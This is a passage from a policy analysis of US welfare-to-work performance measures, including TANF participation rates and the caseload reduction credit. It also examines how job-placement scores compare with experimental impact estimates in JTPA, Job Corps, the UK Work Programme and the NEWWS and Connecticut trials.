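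Families in these programmes generally continue to receive the same or similar benefits, so the change is mostly in accounting. But some states offer two-parent families no cash assistance. In the latest data that Lower-Basch and Burnside cite, 19 states and Washington, D.C., reported no two-parent families in the programmes that count towards the standard. Among the states where the standard still applied in 2023, Maine failed with 87.7% of its two-parent families participating, because it had no credit, while Ohio passed with 21.4%.

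A state can also earn credit by spending more than TANF requires. HHS created this option in 1999 so that a state that used its own money to help more families wouldn't face a higher standard. A formula converts the extra spending into a number of families and subtracts that number from the caseload, although those families are all still receiving aid.

A second *TANF and Work* brief from the Administration for Children and Families (July 2026) argues that much of the surplus is not new spending, because states search their budgets for existing programmes that serve one of TANF's broad purposes and report the money. The agency says these practices are largely why reported state spending rose from $11.4 billion in 2005 to $22 billion in 2025. Others credit the option with encouraging states to maintain spending on poor families when their budgets were in deficit.

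### The 2023 reform and the targets that remained at zero

Once a state's caseload has halved, its standard is zero and its participation rate no longer matters. Congress has responded by moving the base year. The first base year was 1995, and by the early 2000s most states had standards at or near zero. In 2006, Congress moved the base year to 2005, when caseloads had begun to level off, and standards rose for a time. The Fiscal Responsibility Act of 2023 moved it to 2015, effective October 2025. Each move cancels the credit states have already earned, so further caseload declines lower their standards again.

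Under the same law, a family must receive at least $35 a month to count toward the participation rate. HHS proposes to apply this minimum only to families whose sole assistance comes from a separate state programme, and a state can keep counting them if it raises their payments to $35. The law also set up pilots in five states that replace the participation rate with measures of later employment and family outcomes.

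These changes are unlikely to make much difference to the standard. The Administration for Children and Families counts 39 states with a target of zero in fiscal year 2024 and expects 37 in 2026. Lower-Basch and Burnside find 36 for 2024, probably because they leave out the territories, which the federal rules treat as states. Without the credit, only seven states would have reached 50% in 2024. HHS does not expect the new rules to expose more states to penalties, and states rarely pay them anyway. Of about 85 penalties that HHS assessed for 2013 to 2019, fewer than 15 have so far led a state to pay, mainly because states can avoid paying by completing a plan to correct the problem.

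The credit's formula does not measure whether the families who left welfare are working, so removing loopholes such as the extra-spending credit would still leave states free to earn credit by closing cases. The agency is therefore at best half right to say that the credit creates the right incentive by rewarding states for moving families from welfare to work, and that such loopholes undermine it. Most states also did not depend on extra spending in the years before the reform. The Congressional Research Service reports that 22 jurisdictions relied on it to meet their standard in 2007, but only two did by 2020, after further falls in the caseload had made it largely unnecessary.

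Extra spending may become more important under the new base year. The national caseload fell by about 36% between 2015 and 2023, according to figures in CBPP's *TANF Is a Vital Resource for People Facing Hardship*, well short of the 50% drop that would by itself bring a typical state's target to zero. HHS says some states may report more spending to offset the change in base year.

### How the caseload fell

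The number of families on aid peaked at 5.1 million in March 1994. By December 2025 it had fallen by more than 80%, to below 924,000, according to the Congressional Research Service's *PRWORA at 30* (2026), a history of the law that created TANF.

A smaller caseload is good if fewer families need help. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities (CBPP), a research organisation that favours wider access to cash aid, tracks this by comparing the caseload with the number of families with children below the official poverty line.

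| Year | Poor families with children | Families on AFDC or TANF | Families on aid per 100 poor families |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1996 | 6.40 million | 4.38 million | 68 |
| 2001 | 5.31 million | 2.16 million | 41 |
| 2006 | 6.04 million | 1.90 million | 31 |
| 2010 | 7.26 million | 1.98 million | 27 |
| 2023 | 4.69 million | 0.96 million | 21 |

The ratio reached a low of 19 in 2021, and the latest figure is for 2023. The ratio is not quite the percentage of poor families who get aid, since some recipients have incomes above the poverty line for the year. Since late 2006, CBPP has left out families who receive only the small payments to workers and included those whom states moved to programmes outside TANF, so neither manoeuvre affects the recent figures.

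The Congressional Research Service attributes the fall in the caseload to two causes, fewer eligible families and a smaller share of eligible families receiving aid, but does not estimate how much each contributed. CBPP's figures allow a rough estimate. If the 1996 ratio of cases to poor families had still applied in 2001, the fall in poverty alone would have reduced the caseload by about 750,000. The actual reduction was 2.2 million, so lower poverty accounts for about a third of the fall and the lower ratio for the rest. The same calculation for 1996 to 2023 also attributes about a third to lower poverty. This only approximates the split between eligibility and take-up, because states set their income limits well below the poverty line and a poor family may not qualify.

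Between 2006 and 2010, a period that included the 2008 financial crisis, the number of poor families rose by 1.2 million, or 20%, while the caseload rose by about 80,000, or 4%. If the caseload had fallen earlier mainly because fewer families needed the programme, it should have grown more when need rose.

States also rank quite differently on the ratio than on the work standard. In 2022–23, Idaho had 7 families on aid for every 100 poor families, Florida had 10 and California had 65. Idaho's ratio had dropped from 32 to 8 by 2005–06, too early to earn the state any credit in 2023.

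This evidence does not show how much of the fall in the caseload was due to the credit. The same law also introduced time limits, sanctions and the fixed grant. The grant would give states a financial reason to reduce caseloads even without the credit. CBPP blames restrictive eligibility policies for most of the decline in reach, and counts sanctions and time limits among the main causes of the fall in the caseload.

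### Employment, poverty and the dispute over the poorest families

Many families did better after 1996. The number of poor families with children fell by 1.1 million, or 17%, between 1996 and 2001. Employment among single mothers rose strongly, and even Lower-Basch and Burnside, who want to abolish the work requirements, describe its growth since 1996 among single mothers with less education as dramatic. These figures count against the claim that the falling caseload simply recorded families losing help, but they don't show that TANF caused the improvement. The economy was booming in the late 1990s, and Congress had expanded the Earned Income Tax Credit, which tops up the wages of low-paid parents, before it passed the 1996 law.

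The averages may also hide families who became worse off. Trisi (2026), in *Thirty Years of Evidence Show TANF Policies Reduced Access to Cash Assistance*, also published by CBPP, notes that the caseload fell much faster than single mothers' employment rose. In 1996, more families received aid than there were single mothers without paid work. In 2025, 2.8 million single mothers did no paid work, while slightly fewer than a million families received TANF at any point in the year. Some of those mothers presumably had other support, such as disability benefits or a partner's wages, so the gap of 1.8 million is not a count of families with nothing to live on.

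Researchers disagree more sharply about extreme poverty. Kathryn Edin and Luke Shaefer used household surveys to argue that the number of families with children living on less than $2 in cash per person per day rose steeply after the 1996 law. Bruce Meyer and several co-authors replied that surveys miss a lot of income. They linked survey answers to tax and benefit records and concluded that most households that seemed to live on so little were not extremely poor.

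The main question is whether very low reported incomes are real or whether people are failing to report wages and benefits. Underreporting is a serious problem for the survey evidence because a small amount of unreported income is enough to lift a family above $2 a day. It also matters whether food benefits count as income. A family with less than $2 a day in cash can use them to buy groceries but not to pay rent.

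Trisi's evidence on deep poverty, or income below half the poverty line, partly avoids the reporting problem because it corrects for under-reporting of key benefits. Among children in single-mother families, the deep poverty rate rose from 5.4% in 1995 to 7.4% in 2005. Half the poverty line was about $12,000 a year for a family of three in 2023, or roughly $11 per person per day. Trisi could therefore be right that more children fell into deep poverty even if Meyer and his co-authors are right that hardly any families live on $2 a day.

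Comparing 1995 with 2005 can't separate the effects of TANF from those of everything else that changed in that decade. The same objection applies to crediting TANF with the late-1990s fall in poverty. Randomised trials of earlier welfare-to-work programmes are better evidence of cause, and Trisi reports that in those trials work requirements could reduce poverty while increasing deep poverty.

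## Job placements as a score

Unlike the caseload, a placement score doesn't improve when a family's case is closed over a missed appointment. But it still doesn't measure what the job centre contributed.

In the earlier example, Centre A placed 80 of its 100 clients and Centre B only 40, but A's impact was 4 percentage points and B's was 15.

A centre's score is the sum of its baseline, meaning the share of clients who would have found work anyway, and its impact. Across many centres, it follows that

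covariance(score, impact) = variance(impact) + covariance(baseline, impact)

The variance can't be negative, so a placement score has some tendency to pick out the better centres. But it ranks them the wrong way round if centres with high baselines have low enough impacts, as with A and B. Even when baselines and impacts are unrelated, the score can be nearly useless. If baselines have a standard deviation of 10 points and impacts one of 3, it accounts for only 9/109, or about 8%, of the variation in impacts. To tell which case applies to a real programme, an evaluator needs the impact for each centre or kind of client as well as the score.

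### How JTPA scored its centres

The Job Training Partnership Act (JTPA) left more than 620 local training centres largely free to decide whom to admit and how to train them. A centre that beat its performance standard received a modest budget increase. Heckman and colleagues note that the centre could spend the extra money only on future trainees, not on staff bonuses.

Courty and Marschke (2003) report in *Making Government Accountable* that the employment rate at termination carried the most weight for the first decade. This is the share of people leaving the programme who had a job on the day the centre closed their file. Centres also had to keep down their spending per placement. Because their budgets were fixed, they could do this only by placing more people, which gave them a second reason to prefer quick placements to long courses.

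The law's stated aim was a return on investment in human capital, which means higher earnings over many years. The Department of Labor used quick measures because experimental evaluations were slow and expensive. An evaluation of just 16 centres took seven years and, by one estimate, cost more than $21 million.

### Comparing the scores with experimental impacts

That evaluation, the National JTPA Study, let researchers check the scores. Staff at the 16 centres accepted applicants, and a lottery then gave some of them access to JTPA and barred the rest for 18 months. The centres had volunteered, but on average they looked much like JTPA centres elsewhere. *Do Short-Run Performance Measures Predict Long-Run Impacts?* (Heckman, Heinrich and Smith, 2011) used the results for adults aged 22 and over.

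Nobody can observe one person's impact, so the comparison used groups:

1. Divide people into 43 overlapping subgroups by traits recorded before the lottery, such as schooling, time since their last job, receipt of AFDC and training centre.
2. Estimate each subgroup's impact as the difference between its treatment and control averages, scaled up because 37% of the women and 41% of the men offered JTPA never enrolled.
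3. Calculate each subgroup's average on the measures JTPA used, such as employment at exit.
4. Regress the impacts on the measures, one measure at a time, giving more weight to subgroups with more precise impact estimates.

The table shows how much larger or smaller the impact on total earnings was in subgroups that did better on each measure, with standard errors in brackets.

| Short-run measure | Women, 18 months | Women, 30 months | Men, 18 months | Men, 30 months |
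|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hourly wage at exit, per extra $1 | −$578 (304) | −$1,730 (1,281) | +$465 (395) | −$1,406 (1,653) |
| Employment at exit, per extra 10 points | −$12 (94) | −$207 (393) | +$254 (138) | +$367 (587) |
| Weekly earnings 13 weeks after exit, per extra $10 | −$37 (88) | −$121 (365) | +$67 (74) | −$208 (318) |
| Employment 13 weeks after exit, per extra 10 points | +$151 (148) | −$187 (624) | +$258 (249) | +$1,872 (984) |

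If the measures were good proxies, these numbers would be clearly positive. Nine of the 16 are negative, and none is as much as twice its standard error, the usual rough test for whether a coefficient differs from zero. Heckman and colleagues also ran the same regressions for impacts on months of employment. Across all 32 regressions, one coefficient is statistically significant at the 5% level, and it is negative. It shows that women in subgroups with higher exit wages gained less employment over 18 months. Chance alone would produce one or two results significant at that level. The best evidence for the scores comes from the employment measures for men, where three positive coefficients are significant at the weaker 10% level.

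In their 2002 paper on the same data, Heckman and colleagues describe the measures as "weakly, and sometimes perversely" related to long-run impacts. "Weakly" is well supported, since no measure accounts for more than 12% of the variation in impacts and three quarters of the regressions account for less than 4%. Some of that weakness must come from noise, because the subgroup impacts are rough estimates, particularly at 30 months. The chapter prints the same sample sizes for women and men, 4,886 people at 18 months and 1,147 at 30, so one pair is probably a misprint. The evidence for "perversely" is thinner, because few of the negative coefficients are statistically distinguishable from zero.

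Measuring later did not help. Employment and earnings 13 weeks after exit usually predicted impacts less well than the measures taken at exit.

Other programmes give broadly similar results. Heckman and colleagues review six earlier studies; four agree with theirs and two are mixed. The study most favourable to the proxy covered a scheme that trained women on AFDC as home health aides. In that scheme, higher employment and earnings after the course went with larger earnings impacts. The clients were similar and all received the same training, so their baselines probably varied less than those of JTPA's clients, which would make the score a better guide.

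This kind of comparison can miss some of the harm a score does. Suppose classroom training would raise one group's earnings by 100, while job-search help would raise anyone's by 40 and produce better placement figures. A centre under pressure to improve its placement figures moves everyone to job-search help. A researcher who then compares the groups finds the same impact and the same score in both, and misses the extra 60 that the first group would have gained from training.

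The regression can also miss some of the scores' benefits, because it only compares clients with one another. If the scores made staff work harder and every client gained an extra $100, it would attribute none of that gain to the scores. Heckman and colleagues know of only one study of this effect in a job programme. That study, from the United Kingdom, found that incentives raised productivity in small teams but not in large ones.

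### Whether creaming wastes money

The most common complaint about placement scores is that they encourage creaming, which means selecting the clients who are easiest to place. Creaming reduces a programme's total impact only if these clients gain less from the programme than harder-to-place clients would.

Heckman and colleagues tested this by assuming that training doesn't change how people rank by earnings. This let them compare the median earner in the treatment group with the median earner in the control group, and do the same at every other percentile. Among women, the estimated impact on 18-month earnings was zero for the bottom fifth, who had no earnings with or without the programme. It was roughly $800 between the 20th and 90th percentiles, and higher in the top tenth. On these figures, a centre that passed over the hardest-to-place fifth of its applicants would, if anything, have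 raised its total impact, and its choice among the rest hardly mattered.

The results vary by subgroup. Over 30 months, women on AFDC gained about $3,600 in earnings, while other women lost about $900, though both estimates are imprecise. Women on AFDC also tended to earn less afterwards, so a centre choosing clients for their likely score would have turned away some of those who gained most. For men, the evidence points slightly the other way. Heckman and colleagues conclude that creaming had at most a modest effect on efficiency in either direction.

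Creaming may still be unfair. The Act told centres to serve people who could benefit and were most in need, and a centre can neglect the neediest without reducing its total impact.

Staff may also be unable to pick out the clients who would gain most. The Flemish employment service set its caseworkers targets such as having 70% of trainees in work within six months of finishing. *Priority to unemployed immigrants?*, a 2019 evaluation of training in Belgium, found that the caseworkers' assignments of people to courses had almost the same average impact as random assignment. The caseworkers had targets for placements but no information about impacts, so they had little reason to do better.

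The score may have done more damage through its effect on the services centres offered. *Performance Standards and the Potential to Improve Government Performance* (Heckman, Heinrich and Smith, 2011) summarises Carolyn Heinrich's study of a JTPA centre in Illinois. Staff there did favour applicants who were likely to find jobs, but as budgets fell and federal policy changed, they also moved clients from expensive services to cheaper, less cost-effective ones. That kept up the number of clients but reduced what each one received.

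### Choosing the day that counts

JTPA's main measure depended on whether a client had a job on one particular day, and centres had some choice over which day. Under the previous programme they had even more choice, and some kept clients enrolled for two or three years after their last contact. The Department of Labor therefore told JTPA centres to close the file of anyone who had received no services for 90 days.

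Courty and Marschke found that centres generally closed a client's file at once if the client had a job when training ended. If the client found a job later within the 90 days, they closed the file as soon as the job began. They kept all other files open until the 90 days ended. If they had closed every file on the last day of training, their employment rates would have been 20% lower on average.

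Waiting to close a file could have been good practice, since some people need a few weeks to find work. Centres' behaviour at the end of the year is harder to excuse. Suppose a centre needs an employment rate of 64%. It has closed 100 files, 66 of them for people with jobs, and has ten unemployed clients who have finished training. Closing those ten files now would reduce its rate to 60% and lose it the award, so it has a reason to wait until the new year. If 80 of the first 100 clients had jobs, it could close all ten files and still pass with 73%. If only 50 did, it would fail either way and might as well close the files now, so that they don't count against next year's rate. Courty and Marschke found this pattern in the records, with centres that were doing very well or very badly closing unemployed clients' files sooner than centres near the required rate.

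Some of this is only bookkeeping, but it takes staff time. The centres that did the most of it had the smallest earnings gains per client, which Courty and Marschke read as a sign that watching the files took resources away from training. Weak centres may also have had more need to manage their figures, which would produce the same pattern. *An Empirical Investigation of Gaming Responses to Explicit Performance Incentives* (Courty and Marschke, 2004), the published version of the research, concludes that the practice harmed the organisation's true goal.

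In 1990, the Department began replacing the exit measures with employment and earnings over the three months after exit. Courty and Marschke later asked managers at the 16 centres from the national study how they had responded. Of the eleven who answered this part of the survey, nine said that caseworkers had begun keeping track of clients for those three months. Some centres offered childcare, transport or clothing allowances during that time, and caseworkers pressed employers to keep clients on. All of these managers said that contact stopped after the third month. Some of this help probably did make jobs last. But if a caseworker persuades an employer to keep a client for thirteen weeks and the client loses the job in the fourteenth, she has improved the score but done little else.

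### Job Corps centres and their control groups

JTPA's evaluators compared types of client, but researchers studying Job Corps, the largest federal training programme for disadvantaged young people, could compare individual centres. A national experiment had used a lottery to decide which eligible applicants could enrol, and staff had recorded which centre each applicant was likely to attend. Researchers could therefore use the control group to estimate how each centre's students would have fared without the programme.

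*Do Job Corps performance measures track program impacts?* used nine years of follow-up data and found no association between a centre's performance rating and its impact on the main outcomes. The ratings mostly reflected who the students were. Young people at highly rated centres had better results afterwards, but so did the control group members who would have gone to those centres.

Adjusting each centre's rating for the kind of students it takes would give its true impact if the predicted baselines were perfect. Subtracting Centre A's baseline of 76 from its score of 80, and Centre B's 25 from its 40, gives the true impacts of 4 and 15. Fortson and Schochet (2011), in *Analysis of Associations Between Contemporaneous Job Corps Performance Measures and Impact Estimates*, still found no correlation between regression-adjusted ratings and impacts. Schochet (2014), in *When Do Regression-Adjusted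 Performance Measures Track Longer-Term Program Impacts?*, reports that the adjustment changed the centres' ratings but did not make them track impacts. This is probably because the recorded traits leave out much of what decides whether a young person finds work, such as motivation or help from relatives.

None of this means that Job Corps failed. The same experiment found that it improved education, earnings and employment and reduced crime.

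### Temporary jobs and direct hires

A placement score usually counts a job with a temporary-help agency the same as a job with an ordinary employer. Agencies hire quickly, so placing people with them is an easy way to raise the number of placements.

Detroit's welfare-to-work programme, Work First, assigned clients to nonprofit contractors in rotation, which made each client's assignment nearly random. Some contractors placed far more people with temporary agencies than others did. If clients sent to contractors that favoured agencies later earned less than those sent to contractors that favoured ordinary employers, the kind of placement was probably the cause. This assumes that the contractors did not also differ in other help that affected later earnings.

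Autor and Houseman (2010), in *Do Temporary Help Jobs Improve Labor Market Outcomes for Low-Skilled Workers?*, found that placements with ordinary employers substantially raised earnings and employment over seven quarters, while temporary-agency placements did not improve them and may have reduced them. According to an early version of the study, agency jobs raised earnings in the short term, but lower earnings and less frequent work offset the gain over the next one to two years. A score taken soon after placement would include only the short-term gain.

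In *The Effect of Work First Job Placements on the Distribution of Earnings*, Autor, Houseman and Kerr (2017) found that direct hires produced sizable gains for more than half of participants, but that neither kind of placement had a significant effect at the bottom of the earnings distribution.

British schemes also suggest that the kind of job matters. *The Work Programme* (Kay and Marlow, 2020), an assessment published by the UK's Department for Work and Pensions, describes two. Mandatory Work Activity required people to work for up to a month, and its evaluators found no evidence of an impact. The Future Jobs Fund paid for six-month jobs at £6,500 each, and two years later it was still improving employment and benefit receipt by 11 percentage points. The two schemes took different people, so the gap is only a rough guide. The Future Jobs Fund's evaluators also could not tell how many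 of its workers took jobs that somebody else would have had, and placement counts do not include this effect.

### Work-first and training over time

Training takes people out of the labour market for a while, so it looks bad on any early measure. Kay and Marlow cite a study that followed participants in German programmes for eight years. Short courses took about six months to show a benefit and long ones about twelve, and each eventually raised employment by roughly 10 percentage points. Full retraining took 24 months to show any benefit and then raised employment by about 20 points. An agency that judged these courses by participants' employment six months after enrolment would have cut retraining first.

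David Card, Jochen Kluve and Andrea Weber found the same pattern when they combined the results of more than 200 evaluations of job programmes from around the world. According to Kay and Marlow's summary of the findings, impacts are typically close to zero in the short run and become more positive two to three years after a programme ends. Programmes that build skills show larger gains over time.

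American welfare-to-work programmes are an exception. David Greenberg and colleagues reviewed 64 of them and found that training programmes caught up with work-first ones, but that the effects of both fell towards zero after 24 months. Work-first programmes did better overall. The reviewers point out that the programmes offered little or no training, and that any training usually lasted no more than a month or two. Their finding is a fair argument against token courses, but has little bearing on two years of retraining for a new trade.

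A quick placement can therefore be the best option if the only alternative is a few weeks in a classroom. But an early placement score favours work-first programmes whether or not a quick placement is best.

### Creaming and parking in the Work Programme

The United Kingdom tested payment for jobs on a much larger scale with the Work Programme, which took about two million referrals between 2011 and 2017 and cost roughly £2.9 billion. The Department for Work and Pensions hired outside organisations, let them largely decide what help to provide, and paid them mainly for getting people into work and keeping them there. For the largest group, people aged 25 and over who had been claiming unemployment benefit for a year, a provider earned its first job payment only after a client had spent six months in work and off benefit. It could then claim up to twelve smaller payments, one for each further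 four weeks of work.

Six months of work is a much stricter test than one day under JTPA, and a week of agency work would earn a provider nothing. Jobcentres made the referrals, so providers couldn't choose their clients, but they could choose whom to help. A provider could cream by concentrating on clients who needed only a little help to reach six months of work, and could park the rest by keeping them enrolled with very little support. From July 2014, providers received no fee for taking a client on, so they earned nothing for the time they spent on someone who never found lasting work.

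DWP had foreseen this, so it sorted clients into groups and paid providers more for those who were harder to help. But each group had one payment scale for very different people. A 28-year-old with a recent work history and a 60-year-old with a bad back could both be in the largest group, and a provider would earn the same from placing either. Kay and Marlow acknowledge earlier evidence that the programme worked less well for older people and people with health conditions or disabilities. Parking would produce that result, but so would employers' reluctance to hire them.

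Payment by results has had similar problems elsewhere. Koning and Heinrich (2013) note some evidence that such contracts raise measured performance, but often with distortions, and some governments have gone back to fixed payments.

To make the score better reflect the Work Programme's impact, DWP set the minimum target in its contracts 10% above the number of job outcomes it estimated would happen without the programme. By September 2019, providers had achieved 119% of the target, or about 31% more outcomes than that estimate. That would be an excellent result if the estimate was right, but DWP had no comparison group to check it against, and Kay and Marlow warn against treating the figure as a measure of effectiveness.

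The second was more reliable. Within each area, DWP assigned clients at random to one of two or three providers, and later sent more clients to the better performers. While the random assignment lasted, providers in the same area had the same baseline on average, so the difference in their job outcomes was a fair estimate of the difference in their impacts. That difference still could not show whether any of the providers was better than no programme.

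### What the Work Programme added

Nobody could measure that for most of the time the programme ran, because it had started everywhere at once. Kay and Marlow were able to measure it after referrals stopped in March 2017. They compared people in the largest group who reached a year on benefit between January and March with people who reached it between April and June, too late to join. They matched the two sets on recorded traits and followed each for two years.

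Only 38% of the earlier set took part, because jobcentre staff made referrals by hand and left many people out. Comparing only the participants with the later set would have introduced selection bias, so Kay and Marlow compared everyone who was eligible and divided the difference by 0.38, assuming that people who didn't take part were unaffected.

By this estimate, taking part led to 46 more days in work and off benefit over two years, and 70 fewer days on out-of-work benefits. Kay and Marlow compared other neighbouring cohorts to see how much results drifted over time, and found differences equivalent to at most 16 days of work and 22 days of benefit per participant. The estimated impact is well above that, so it is probably real, though its size is uncertain. The estimate could be too low because, among other things, the labour market was gradually improving and 20% of the later set went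 on to other schemes, against 10% of the earlier one.

A programme can put extra people in work even if its score is a poor measure of impact. The hypothetical Centres A and B both have a positive impact although the score ranks them the wrong way round, and Job Corps was much the same. The Work Programme's payments also had one advantage. A provider with a fixed list of clients collects the same fee for people who would have found lasting work anyway, however little it does for them. It can earn more only by raising a client's chance of six months in work, which is an impact. Parking is consistent with this incentive, since it means spending nothing on the clients whose chances would rise least. That may be unfair to them, but the average impact can still be positive.

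The result applies to one group at the end of the programme, when providers had six years' experience and referrals were low. Kay and Marlow warn against extending it to the early years, when unemployment was higher and providers were missing their targets. They are also DWP analysts assessing a DWP programme. An outside academic reviewed their methods but did not have access to the data.

The programme returned an estimated £1.50 to the public finances within two years for each pound it cost, with a range of £1.00 to £2.01. Benefit savings alone came to £0.83. If the effects lasted another two years, the total return would be £3.21, but that is an extrapolation.

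The fall in benefit days was larger than the rise in days of work. Of the 70 fewer days on benefit, about 24 were days when the person was neither claiming nor in a recorded job. Some of these people may have been self-employed or living on a partner's wages, and others may have had very little income. Kay and Marlow did not study earnings, so their results cannot show whether participants ended up with more money.

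## Earnings, family income and children in the welfare-to-work trials

In the United States, researchers did measure income for an earlier set of mandatory programmes, and found that most raised earnings but had little effect on total income.

The National Evaluation of Welfare-to-Work Strategies (NEWWS) tested eleven programmes in seven places during the 1990s. *How Effective Are Different Welfare-to-Work Approaches?* (Hamilton, Freedman and colleagues, 2001) reports the final results for more than 40,000 single parents, mostly mothers, followed for five years. A lottery assigned each parent to a programme or a control group. Parents in a programme had to take part or risk a benefit cut. Those in the control group had no such obligation for at least the first three years, and could look for courses or job-search help on their own.

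Four of the programmes pushed people towards jobs quickly. The other seven started most people in education, usually basic reading and maths or preparation for the GED, an alternative to a high school diploma. Atlanta, Grand Rapids and Riverside each ran one programme of each kind and used a single lottery to assign people to one of the two programmes or the control group. Portland's programme put jobs first, but its caseworkers sent some people on short courses and encouraged the rest to hold out for work that paid about 25% more than the minimum wage.

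### Employment and earnings

Most parents in the control groups found work without help. Over the five years, the share who worked at some point ranged from 66% in Riverside to 88% in Grand Rapids, which left the programmes little room to raise it. Only three of the eleven programmes raised it by more than three percentage points. The programmes did more to increase how long people worked and how much they earned. Nine raised total earnings by a statistically significant amount, and the largest increase by far was Portland's, at $5,150 per person, or 25%. Oklahoma City's programme, which barely enforced its mandate, had no effect on earnings.

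All eleven programmes reduced the time families spent on welfare. On the scores that agencies commonly use, then, nearly all of them succeeded.

The gains in employment mostly faded by the end of the fifth year, while the reductions in welfare often continued. In the jobs-first programme in Grand Rapids, the share of people on welfare was then about three percentage points lower than in the control group, but the share who had worked that year was also about three points lower. Some parents had apparently left welfare for a job, lost the job and not gone back on welfare. Hamilton and colleagues suggest that the national mood after the 1996 welfare law may have discouraged them from returning.

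Education-first programmes did not catch up over the five years. In the three places that ran both kinds, the education-first version cost 40% to 90% more and did not produce higher earnings. This is weak evidence against education in general, because fewer than a quarter of the parents who entered these programmes without a diploma or GED had obtained one after five years, and none of the programmes emphasised college.

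### How lost benefits offset higher earnings

When a parent on welfare earns more, her cash benefit and Food Stamps (help with buying groceries) usually fall. She also pays payroll tax, but may receive a larger Earned Income Tax Credit. The programme's effect on her measured income is

change in earnings + change in cash welfare + change in Food Stamps + change in tax credit − change in payroll tax

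The table shows the average effect per person over five years, in dollars. The tax column is the change in total income minus the other changes.

| Programme | Earnings | Cash welfare | Food Stamps | Tax credit less payroll tax | Total income |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portland, jobs first | +5,150 | −2,746 | −827 | +293 | +1,870 |
| Atlanta, jobs first | +2,459 | −881 | −428 | +2 | +1,152 |
| Atlanta, education first | +2,017 | −710 | −159 | −15 | +1,133 |
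| Detroit, education first | +1,460 | −561 | −334 | +6 | +571 |
| Columbus, education first, two caseworkers per family | +1,410 | −1,105 | −648 | +97 | −246 |
| Columbus, education first, one caseworker per family | +2,055 | −1,523 | −1,025 | +52 | −441 |
| Riverside, jobs first | +2,549 | −2,710 | −888 | +174 | −875 |
| Grand Rapids, education first | +846 | −1,767 | −387 | +61 | −1,247 |
| Grand Rapids, jobs first | +1,552 | −2,552 | −615 | +182 | −1,433 |
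| Riverside, education first | +1,361 | about −2,950 | −1,013 | about +215 | −2,387 |

A simple average of these ten programmes gives an earnings gain of about $2,090 and an income loss of about $190. Control group incomes were roughly $40,000 over the same five years, so the average change in income was tiny. (The evaluation has no total income figure for Oklahoma City.)

Only two of the ten changes in total income are statistically significant, and both are losses. The loss in Riverside's education-first programme, which took only people who lacked a diploma, basic skills or English, was 6% of income and is very unlikely to be due to chance. The loss in Grand Rapids' jobs-first programme is significant only at the 10% level. The other eight results are consistent with no change, but some are imprecise. Portland's estimate is compatible with anything from a loss of about $700 to a gain of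 about $4,400, so we can't conclude that the programme had no effect on income.

The jobs-first programmes in Atlanta and Riverside raised earnings by almost the same amount, but measured income rose by $1,152 in Atlanta and fell by $875 in Riverside. Most of the difference comes from the benefit system, because Georgia paid so little cash welfare that parents there had less to lose. Over five years, the average control group member received nearly $10,000 in welfare in Atlanta and about $18,000 in Riverside. An evaluator who looked only at earnings would have rated the two programmes equally good.

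The share of people who ever worked would have been an even worse guide. The two Riverside programmes raised this share most, by 8.4 and 5.8 percentage points, and measured income fell in both.

### Who gained from the savings

A broader accounting by Hamilton and colleagues also included fringe benefits, income and sales taxes, and Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes. By this measure, the average participant in the jobs-first programme in Grand Rapids lost $2,254 over five years, while the government gained $2,908 after paying for the programme. In Portland, the government gained $5,235 per person and the average participant lost $615.

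The figures for participants may be too pessimistic because they include Medicaid at its cost to the government, which may be more than it is worth to a family. After five years, none of the seven programmes with survey data had changed the share of parents or children with health coverage, although most had moved some people from public to private insurance.

Portland's average loss also combines opposite results for two groups. Parents who entered without a diploma or GED gained $1,084, while those who had one lost $1,751. In Atlanta, the better-educated parents' measured income, on the narrower definition used in the table, rose by about $1,500 to $2,000 over five years, while the incomes of parents without a diploma barely changed. A programme's effect on a family's income therefore depended on where the family lived and on the parent's schooling, and even these subgroup averages could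 combine gains for some families with losses for others.

### Connecticut's Jobs First

Connecticut's Jobs First programme, which began in 1996, changed the benefit rules and required people to look for work. In *Jobs First*, Bloom, Scrivener and colleagues (2002) evaluated the programme using a lottery that assigned nearly 5,000 single-parent families in Manchester and New Haven to either the new rules or the old AFDC rules.

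Jobs First limited families to 21 months of cash aid, with possible six-month extensions. During that time, a parent could take a job and keep her whole grant as long as she earned less than the federal poverty level. Economists call this an earnings disregard, because the agency ignores some or all of a parent's earnings when it calculates her benefit. AFDC's disregard was much smaller, only $90 a month after a parent had worked for a year.

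Suppose a mother's full grant is $500 a month and the poverty level for her family is $1,150. For simplicity, suppose also that AFDC cuts her grant by a dollar for each dollar she earns above $90. The table also leaves out taxes and Food Stamps.

| Monthly earnings | Income under AFDC after a year of work | Income under Jobs First before the time limit | Income under Jobs First after the grant stops |
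|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $500 | $500 | $0 |
| $300 | $590 | $800 | $300 |
| $800 | $800 | $1,300 | $800 |
| $1,300 | $1,300 | $1,300 | $1,300 |

Compared with AFDC, the mother who earns $800 gains $500 a month at first and loses nothing later. A mother who cannot find work gains nothing at first and later loses the whole grant. A mother who earns $1,300 could cut her hours, earn $1,100 and collect the grant, for a total of $1,600. Her income would rise, but an evaluator would record a fall in earnings.

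Extensions protected many of the families in the top two rows. Just over half of Jobs First recipients reached the time limit within four years, and about two-thirds of them received at least one extension because they had little or no work and the agency judged that they had tried to find some. Most of the parents whose grants stopped had jobs.

On average, Jobs First raised employment and earnings and reduced welfare receipt. Wilde, Rosen and colleagues later studied deaths among the same participants. Their paper, *Impact of Welfare Reform on Mortality*, reports an employment rate over the four years of 56% under Jobs First and 49% under AFDC. In the last quarter of the fourth year, 19% of the Jobs First group were on welfare, against 28% of the AFDC group. Bloom and colleagues put the gain in earnings over four years at about $1,800, or 7%. The parents who faced the most serious barriers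 to work gained about $3,600, or 37%.

Connecticut's Jobs First program raised families' income from earnings and public assistance by about $2,400, or 6%, which was more than it raised their earnings. Before taxes and tax credits, family income rose by about $1.33 for each extra dollar earned in Jobs First, compared with about 31 cents in Portland. Total welfare payments were similar in the two Connecticut groups, so the extra income beyond earnings probably came mostly from Food Stamps. Jobs First also ignored earnings up to the poverty level when calculating Food Stamps.

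That four-year total does not show how the effect changed over time. Jobs First families had more income than the AFDC group while they could combine wages with the full grant, but the advantage disappeared once they began reaching the time limit. Because they initially received more in benefits than the AFDC group, a score based on welfare spending would have rated the programme worst when it was helping families most, and would have improved as their income gains disappeared. The programme had few consistent effects on material hardship, which was common in both groups.

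In *What Mean Impacts Miss*, Bitler, Gelbach and Hoynes (2006) compared the Jobs First and AFDC groups at many points in the income distribution, not only at the average. They found that the average effect combined gains in some parts of the distribution with losses in others, as one would expect from the rules. This comparison cannot identify which families lost.

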